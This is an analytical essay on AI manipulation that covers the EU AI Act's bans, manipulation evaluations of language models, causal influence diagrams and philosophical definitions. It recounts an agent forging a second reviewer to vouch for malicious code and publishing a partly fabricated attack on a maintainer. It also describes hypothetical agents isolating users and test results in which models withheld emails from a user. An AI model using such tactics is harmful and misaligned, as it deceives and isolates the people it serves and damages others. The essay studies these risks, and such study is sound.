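Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't mention informed decisions or require a particular technique, so it seems more likely to cover pressure that doesn't involve deception.

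Some of the European Commission's examples support this. One is a robot that assists older people and forces them to act against their free choice. Another is a toy that rewards children with points and praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. A third is a game that studies each child and sets unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. The game resembles the experiments with the two squares, but the harm is likely to be far greater than the loss of a few cents. The robot doesn't fit well with the idea that manipulation is a trick, because the older person may understand perfectly well what it is making them do. But the guidelines refer back to their discussion of Article 5(1)(a) to explain what distorting behaviour means, so an authority could still look for evidence that the person's decision was impaired.

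This wider protection covers only certain people. Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not count because anybody can be lonely, although exploiting it may break Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) would therefore not cover an adult whom a chatbot had gradually separated from her friends unless she was also, for example, old, disabled or poor. It would have covered Adam Raine, who was 16, and the guidelines specifically mention children's tendency to become attached to AI systems.

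Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, comes closer to covering a person's social environment. It prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The prohibition can apply even if nobody influences the scored person's decisions, because it covers how others treat her as a result of the score.

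Suppose an office assistant rates how cooperative colleagues are from months of their messages, and advises everyone to leave one woman out of new projects because she went quiet during a family illness. The ratings could well fall under Article 5(1)(c), because excluding her is out of proportion to anything she did. If the assistant used her private messages to decide whether to recommend her for a flat, it would also be judging her in a context unrelated to the one the messages came from. This too is an interpretation, but it stretches the text less than applying Article 5(1)(a) to the same case would.

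The rule applies only when people are scored or classified, though. An agent that writes one hostile post about someone hasn't scored them. The bots that helped players drop defectors did classify people, but only by their behavior in the previous round, and the players used that information in the same game. Dropping someone for refusing to share is also a fairly proportionate response.

### A forged reviewer, a public attack and a redrawn network

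Three cases from earlier show how far the provisions reach, if we suppose that an ordinary product on the EU market did what the agent or researchers did. We need to suppose this because the Act excludes some of the original circumstances. It does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. AISI meant to run its test in a simulated network, but its agent reached real people, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply. People who use AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from a deployer's obligations, and this exemption might have protected MJ Rathbun's operator. It does not cover criminal activity, and providers remain responsible for the system itself.

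The forged reviewer fits Article 5(1)(a) best. An agent that submits malicious code and then vouches for it under a second name presents false information to make a maintainer accept the code. If the maintainer accepts it, he makes a decision he would not otherwise have made, and his program's users suffer the harm. The ban can still apply even though the attempt failed, because it also covers techniques with the objective of distorting behaviour, and harm that is likely but has not occurred.

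The Act separately requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This would give limited protection, because two accounts could each carry an accurate AI label and still look like two independent reviewers.

The public attack is harder to bring under the Act. Shambaugh understood his situation and did not reverse his refusal, so his own decision is a poor basis for a case. The decisions of the post's readers are a better basis, because the post mixed facts with fabrications. If an employer believed the fabrications and turned him down, that employer would have made an uninformed decision that harmed another person. An authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely, without a particular employer to cite as an example. The case would be even weaker if the post had contained only true statements, selected to hurt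 him.

In the voting game, the researchers misled voters without showing them anything false. The ban could still cover such an arrangement. The guidelines cite the consumer-law principle that accurate information can mislead when its presentation distorts a decision, and they list misdirection among the subliminal techniques. The yellow voters did not know what the whole group intended, which impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The main difficulty in applying the ban is showing harm, because losing a vote is not in itself a physical, psychological or financial injury, although under the guidelines wider harm to society can add to individual harm. A system meant to influence elections would more naturally count as high-risk under the Act, and so be regulated but not banned.

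### Early enforcement

There has been little time to test the ban. The rules for enforcing it were due to apply from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the ban itself. When the European Commission asked member states at a meeting whether the list of prohibitions needed changing, most of those present saw no need, largely because they had no experience of applying it. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation proposed further prohibitions.

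One suggestion was to ban AI-generated personas used for political messaging, which are roughly what a swarm of fake citizens would consist of. The Commission grouped this with suggestions that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, given current uses of AI and reported incidents. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread harmful software, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered these well enough for now.

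It did promise to watch AI companions closely. Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, had argued in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) that the Act was unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also doubts that labels help, since a user can know she is talking to a machine and still become attached to it.

The guidelines partly address his point by recognising harm that accumulates over time. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. But under the guidelines, the harm is the user's death or illness, and her loss of friends would matter legally only as a step towards it. An authority that waited for clear signs of psychological harm might intervene long after she had lost the people who could have helped her.

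Early enforcement may also concentrate on images. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland have opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexual images, such as those made with X's chatbot Grok. These investigations may clarify the new bans and other laws more than Article 5(1)(a).

### Testing a model on 10,101 people

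Developers face a different problem from regulators, since they want to know before release whether a model will manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health.

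Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one answer. The researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics for half of these participants, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone for the other half.

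Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or put part of their bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The researchers revealed at the end that the organisations and products were fictitious.

The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and pressure to conform. A second AI model counted these cues in the conversations about public policy. Efficacy is how often people changed their opinion or acted as the model urged, compared with those who read the cards.

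When told to use manipulative tactics, the model included at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its replies. Without that instruction it still did so in 8.8 percent. Yet the extra cues often made no detectable difference to what people thought or did:

| Subject | The model compared with the cards | Did telling it to manipulate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed opinions and won petition signatures more often | No significant difference |
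| Finance | Changed opinions and got people to invest their bonus more often | Only in strengthening opinions people already held |
| Health | Mixed; without the instruction, it strengthened opinions less often than the cards | Yes, in reversing opinions |

Much of what the test recorded may be ordinary persuasion, because a conversation, unlike a set of cards, can answer someone's particular doubts. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effects of good arguments from those of manipulative ones. Results also differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems fairly harmless in the UK may not be in India.

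The model was less likely to sway people when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. If the correlations hold up, they would fit the families' complaint about chatbots, since telling a user that her friends don't really know her can make her doubt the people around her.

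### What the test could not detect

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are set up. Their account is close to Raz's, which they cite. Their definition also excludes most of what Noggle calls situational manipulation, so their test does not cover it.

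The set-up would have excluded manipulation of a participant's social environment anyway, because the model talked to one participant at a time and could not reach anyone else that participant knew. The test could detect a model telling Ruth that the people in group A are unpleasant, or that everybody sensible chooses B, but not a model writing to group A, because the test included no such group. The researchers acknowledge that a test of two-way conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups, and they leave companionship and romance to future work.

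Longer conversations or more participants would not fix this. If an agent had access to everyone's messages and an AI judge checked what it sent Ruth for manipulative cues, the judge would find none, because the agent never contacts her. Ruth would correctly report that group A had become less attractive. To detect the influence, the researchers would have to read what the agent sent to other people and record what each option was actually worth to Ruth before and after it sent those messages.

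Researchers could do this with the games described earlier. They could have several people play for small sums, let an agent send messages to all of them, and give it the goal of getting one player to make a certain choice. They could tell from the payoffs whether the agent had changed that player's mind or her options. People could take part without much risk, since at worst they would lose a few dollars and be on bad terms with strangers for an hour.

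Google DeepMind used the same method for the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document describing the model at release. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in their public documents, but that standards for testing it are still at an early stage. The definition developers settle on will affect what they look for, and a model that passes every conversation test could still behave as MJ Rathbun did if someone gives it a blog.

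### Narrow and wide definitions

A narrow definition is easier to enforce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing conditions already set a high threshold and include some very subjective elements. If changing people's options also counted as manipulation, authorities would have to distinguish the agent that makes group A worse from the one that finds more money for group B, and the developer's cheap bakery from the honest competitor's, and companies could hardly know in advance what was legal. A broader definition might even cover personalised advertising, which changes what people see in order to change what they buy. The Commission considers such advertising "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

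Other laws cover many of the wrongs that a narrow definition leaves out. Someone who spreads lies about Shambaugh may be liable for defamation, and someone who slips malicious code into a program may be committing a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that EU data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and that the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through interface design. The new bans on sexual images suggest that legislators can fill a gap once they have seen it.

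But those laws mostly depend on finding someone who did wrong. Shambaugh would have had trouble suing an operator who stayed anonymous, and could have sued for defamation only after the post was up. The AI Act can require a provider to build in safeguards before anyone is hurt. Some arrangements also break none of the other laws. For example, an assistant that holds back group A's replies until Ruth has given up waiting has not defamed or threatened anyone. Legislators could prohibit such arrangements later, but that would do little for the first victims.

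The case for a narrow definition is stronger for the law than for testing. If a ban is too broad, an honest company may be fined 7 percent of its turnover for changing someone's circumstances in a way that people do every day, whereas an overly broad test only wastes some of researchers' time on a harmless result. Developers therefore have little reason to limit their tests to what Article 5 prohibits. Akbulut and colleagues already go beyond it by counting manipulative cues that cause no significant harm, and they could also count what a model does to the people around the user.

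## Comparing the cases by how the influence travels

Developers who want to count what a model does to the people around a user have to trace how each of its actions reaches her. A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, makes this easier. For a single choice, the diagram needs five points: what the AI does, the person's circumstances, her beliefs, her decision and the outcome. "Beliefs" here also covers her desires and emotions. Influence can travel by four routes, and the agent recruiting Ruth for group B could use any of them:

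- Message to belief to decision: it tells her that the people in group A are unpleasant, and she picks B.
- Circumstances to decision: it turns the members of A against her, so that A really is worse for her.
- Circumstances to belief to decision: it lets her visit A only on its worst afternoons, so that real events give her a false impression.
- Circumstances to outcome: it registers her with B whatever she picks.

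### Holding one thing still at a time

If the outcome changed but the person's decision did not, the influence acted directly on the outcome. If her decision changed, answering two questions shows how. The first is whether she would still have decided differently if her circumstances had changed as they did but her beliefs had stayed the same. The second is whether she would still have decided differently if her beliefs had changed as they did but her circumstances had stayed the same.

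The test should hold fixed how accurately Ruth sees her options and how much she cares about what they offer, rather than every belief she has, because people usually respond to their circumstances by noticing them. When the agent turns the members of A against Ruth, she picks B only because she sees that they are cold. If she still thought A was worth 10, she would pick A, and the test would wrongly count this as influence through her beliefs. Her opinion of A may therefore change, but only in line with the facts.

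What Ruth thinks A is worth equals its real worth plus her error, and she picks A if the total is above 6. Without interference, the total is 10 + 0. The lie makes it 10 − 5. Without the error she would pick A again, so the lie worked through her beliefs. Turning the members of A against her makes the total 5 + 0. She has no error to correct and would return to A only if its real worth recovered, so this influence worked through her circumstances.

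Sometimes an agent must change both a person's options and her beliefs about them to change her choice. Suppose it makes A worse by 3 and also leads her to underrate it by 2. A is now worth 7, but she values it at 5 and picks B, although neither change would have been enough alone. An agent can also do more than it needs to. If either ruining A or lying about it would have been enough, and the agent did both, undoing only one would not lead her to choose A again.

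The test does not distinguish a lie from a visit arranged for a bad afternoon, because both leave A at 10 and give Ruth the same error. Telling them apart requires finding out where the error came from. This matters for detection because someone searching the agent's messages might find the lie but would find nothing false in the visiting arrangements.

The test also depends on knowing what the person would otherwise have chosen. Experimenters can estimate this from a comparison group, but a court hearing one family's case has none and must rely on judgement.

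### What an AI has reason to influence

Influence diagrams were originally a tool for helping people make decisions. AI researchers later used them to work out what a system trained to maximise some reward would have reason to do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used them to analyse which parts of its surroundings a system might have an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defined an "instrumental control incentive".

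A system has this incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to its reward. Let U be the system's total reward, and let U* be the reward it would get if X alone responded as though the system had made some decision d, while everything else followed its actual decision. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of U* and U differ given what the system has observed. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows the incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision, through X, to its reward.

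Their example is a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows affect a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the recommender may get more reward by changing her opinions. They suggested rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts she would have made with her original opinions, so that changing her mind would earn it nothing. In Ruth's case, the recruiting agent's messages affect the attitudes of group A, which affect her decision and therefore the agent's reward.

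A diagram like this shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and whoever draws it must already know the causal links.

### Closing one route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the repair into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm on purpose, as a person's political beliefs might be. A path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. Designers score an action by calculating the reward it would earn if it had all its other effects but the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. The method is meant to stop a system from using people's beliefs as a means to its goal, without requiring anyone to specify which beliefs are good.

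In one simulation, an agent fetches an ice cream. The short way earns 10 points, but a person is blocking it. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent trained with the person's position marked as delicate goes the long way, because its score assumes that the person is still on the path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

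An agent that can no longer gain from one kind of influence may switch to another. Suppose the recruiting agent earns 1 point if Ruth joins group B. An honest description of B would succeed 20 percent of the time, a lie about A 90 percent, turning the members of A against her 60 percent, and tampering with the registration 50 percent. An ordinary agent would lie. If its designers make Ruth's tastes and mistakes delicate, lying earns nothing, and the agent does best by turning the members of A against her. That still works because she can avoid people who dislike her without changing her tastes or making a mistake.

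The designers could go further and protect all her beliefs about the two groups, including the accurate ones. Turning the members of A against her would then gain the agent nothing, and neither would the honest description. Tampering with the registration would still succeed half the time, because it does not depend on what she thinks. A rule meant to stop the agent from misleading her would therefore push it towards overriding her choice instead of talking to her.

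Designers can add the registration and the colleagues to the protected list, but only if they think to include them. Farquhar et al. list drawing the right diagram as one difficulty of using their method. Designers also cannot establish path-specific effects by experiment, except for effects within a single time step, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. An agent with a blog and an email account has far more routes of influence than a recommender that picks posts, and nobody can simulate very well how a research group responds to gossip.

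A protected area can still suffer side effects, so Farquhar and colleagues require it to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In another simulation, recommenders with path-specific objectives changed users' tastes more slowly than ordinary ones, with little loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

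### What later work has found

Protecting people's original preferences can also keep them from changing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie as he was at the start. If he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought at the time, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them. A system that serves his preferences at each moment can instead gain by making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

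*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that researchers have since used the same family of diagrams to define honesty, deception and manipulation. Tests on actual systems still mostly measure what people believe. For instance, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses shifts in users' beliefs to judge whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter it. That measure would not detect a change in how other people treat the user.

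One recent test comes closer to the route from circumstances to belief. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave six language models an inbox of 20 emails to sort for a product manager. A hidden instruction told them that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against their performance. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the six withheld such messages from the user over 25 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. Claude almost never withheld them. An assistant that holds back group A's replies to Ruth would do much the same.

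Zaman and colleagues also found that a model's ranking on one task barely predicted its ranking on another. Across five other tasks, including bargaining, debate and sales, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only six models, any single correlation is unreliable, but the low average is a reason not to clear a model for all tasks based on one good result. The researchers follow Akbulut and colleagues in treating constraints on people's actions as coercion, not manipulation, so none of their tasks measures whether a model worsens someone's real options to steer them.

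### The cases side by side

The table begins with cases where the influence travels mainly through the target's beliefs and ends with cases where it travels mainly through circumstances. The row on chatbots describes what the families allege.

| Case | What the AI changed | Real or forged? | Did beliefs stay accurate? | What the truth would restore | Who gained | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
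| Invented reviewer | Apparent support for a code change | Forged | Not if the maintainer trusted the reviewer | The whole choice, if it came in time | Nobody, since the maintainer refused | Nobody |
| Rewards on two squares | When each square paid | Real | No | Most of the choice | The algorithm, by its own score | Players agreed to the game but not to the steering |
| Selfish trustee | How much it repaid | Real | No, early repayments misled players | A chance to stop in time, but not a fair partner | The algorithm | Players agreed to the game |
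| Voting game | Who saw whose intentions | Real, apart from the bots | Not about the overall balance | The choice, if enough voters learned it | The favoured party, and both if it avoided deadlock | Players agreed to the game |
| Chatbots and isolation | Users' view of others, then their contact with them | Real | Disputed | Some relationships | Perhaps the company, through heavier use | Users agreed only to use a chatbot |
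| Post about Shambaugh | Readers' opinion of him | Real reactions to partly false claims | His did, some readers' did not | Nothing if only he knew it, part of his reputation if readers did | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Nobody |
| Shared-pool planner | How many units each player received | Real | Mostly | No lost units | The group, on average | Players agreed to the game but had no vote on the planner |
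| Bots that helped players drop defectors | Who had links to whom | Real | Yes | No lost links | Mainly cooperators | Players could refuse offers, but not stop others from dropping them |

The route the influence takes has little to do with who gained from it or who agreed to it. The shared-pool planner and the post about Shambaugh both changed people's real circumstances, but the planner made most players richer, while the post helped nobody.

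### Cases that fit badly

The post about Shambaugh belongs to two routes because it affected readers and Shambaugh differently. In a diagram of a reader's choice, the post is a message that changes the reader's belief. That belief is one of the circumstances in a diagram of Shambaugh's choice, so each diagram must be labeled with the person whose choice it describes. Shambaugh never changed his decision, so the test can only classify the attempt to influence him.

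In the voting game, the influence affects voters on the same side in different ways. A yellow voter who switches because her poll misleads her is influenced through a false belief. Another who knows the true numbers but is outvoted is affected only through the outcome.

The planner that kept defectors among cooperators raises a different problem. If seeing cooperation made players want to cooperate, the planner changed what they wanted by changing their circumstances, without giving them any false beliefs. Good company has the same effect on people, and few would call it a trick. The column on accurate beliefs cannot capture such cases, in which desires change while beliefs stay accurate.

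The method is hardest to apply to chatbots. A user's opinion of her friends and her contact with them keep changing each other, so the arrows would have to run in a circle, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. Giving each week its own set of points removes the circle, but the answer then depends on the week. In the first week, correcting her beliefs would restore both her opinion of her friends and her contact with them, but by the thirtieth she may have nobody to call even though she sees her situation accurately. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams struggle with relationships that change over time.

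### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Tracing a route does not establish whether anyone meant to use it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They set out four criteria that a definition could use:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training.
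- Intent: the system acts as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

Carroll and colleagues do not claim that these form a finished definition. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, or find a harmful tactic by trying things at random. Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and for a recommender that baseline might be random posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all.

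The agent that secretly turns group A against Ruth meets all four criteria. Once she finds out, its influence is no longer covert. Carroll and colleagues say that people who know about an influence and do not assent to it are being coerced, not manipulated. But they also cite the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. If Ruth could accept either A at 5 or B at 6, the influence is neither manipulation nor coercion.

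Intent is the hardest criterion to measure. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical test. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get it. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

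The same question separates the developer's cheap bakery from the honest competitor's, since only the developer would lose his reason to open if the sale were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. The same condition applies to control incentives. When they infer intention from observed behaviour, they assume that the agent reliably adapts when its situation changes. Real systems may not, so a failure to adapt is weak evidence that an agent had no intention.

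### Influence without care

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that people can manipulate without a bad intention. They manipulate when they choose a method because it works and not because it helps the other person see her reasons. He calls this negligence and compares it to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk without regard for the truth. A partner who sulks without any plan can therefore manipulate, and so can a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning.

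This account is unclear about cases where someone changes the target's situation. The recruiting agent turns group A against Ruth purely because it works, which sounds like manipulation. But it works only if she sees that she now has a reason to avoid A. One of Klenk's formal conditions is whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons. The agent would have, so by this condition it does not manipulate Ruth.

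Klenk might reply that the agent is closer to a coercer, since coercers also rely on giving their victims good reasons to comply. Yet one of his own examples of manipulation is Taylor, who hates drinking but drinks because he fears losing his cheap room in a fraternity house. If the threat is real, Taylor's reason is as good as Ruth's. The informal idea of not caring fits both cases better than the formal conditions do.

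### Side effects and who answers for them

Suppose an AI promotes one scientist's work so aggressively that colleagues lose faith in her rival, who eventually leaves the field. The AI gains nothing from the rival's departure, so it has no incentive to cause it and, by Ward and colleagues' test, did not intend it. The case meets Carroll and colleagues' criterion of harm and may meet that of covertness, but it does not meet those of incentive and intent. Klenk's account might cover the AI's influence on the colleagues, if the AI chose its claims only for their effect. It does not cover the influence on the rival, because the AI never chose a method of influencing the rival.

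Klenk comes closer in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, which starts from the person affected. Her behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, even if whatever caused the injustice has no intentions and cannot act. One of his examples is Langdon Winner's account of underpasses built so low that they kept certain classes of people from reaching places of recreation. On this view, the rival was manipulated if the loss of her colleagues' trust was unjust and explains why she left. But someone must first decide what her colleagues owed her, which is again the difficulty about entitlement.

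It may be easier to settle whether someone is responsible for an influence than whether the influence is manipulative. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) finds problems with attributing a manipulative intention to a social media company, its employees or its algorithm. He proposes that online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could have refrained. This is negligence in the more familiar sense of taking a preventable risk.

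Graff's conditions for autonomy concern how people decide, specifically whether they can respond to good reasons and whether those reasons fit their wider commitments. Ruth responds to a very good reason when she avoids a hostile group, so his account may miss part of what she has lost. His standard of predictable and avoidable risk could still extend to people's options and standing with others. It would then cover the rival scientist too, if somebody could have foreseen what would happen to her.

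Usually several people could have foreseen part of the influence. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing an AI system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility for its safety. A developer can expect that an agent given a goal and an email account will sometimes write to third parties, and can test for this before release. Whoever deploys the agent knows more than the developer about which colleagues or customers it can reach. The person instructing the agent may be the only one able to stop a particular message. MJ Rathbun's operator largely gave up that chance by telling the agent to respond on its own.

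Some side effects will surprise all of them. The rival's departure might be one, if nothing like it had happened before. But if the same system drives away a second and a third scientist, the people who run it can no longer say they did not know it could do this.
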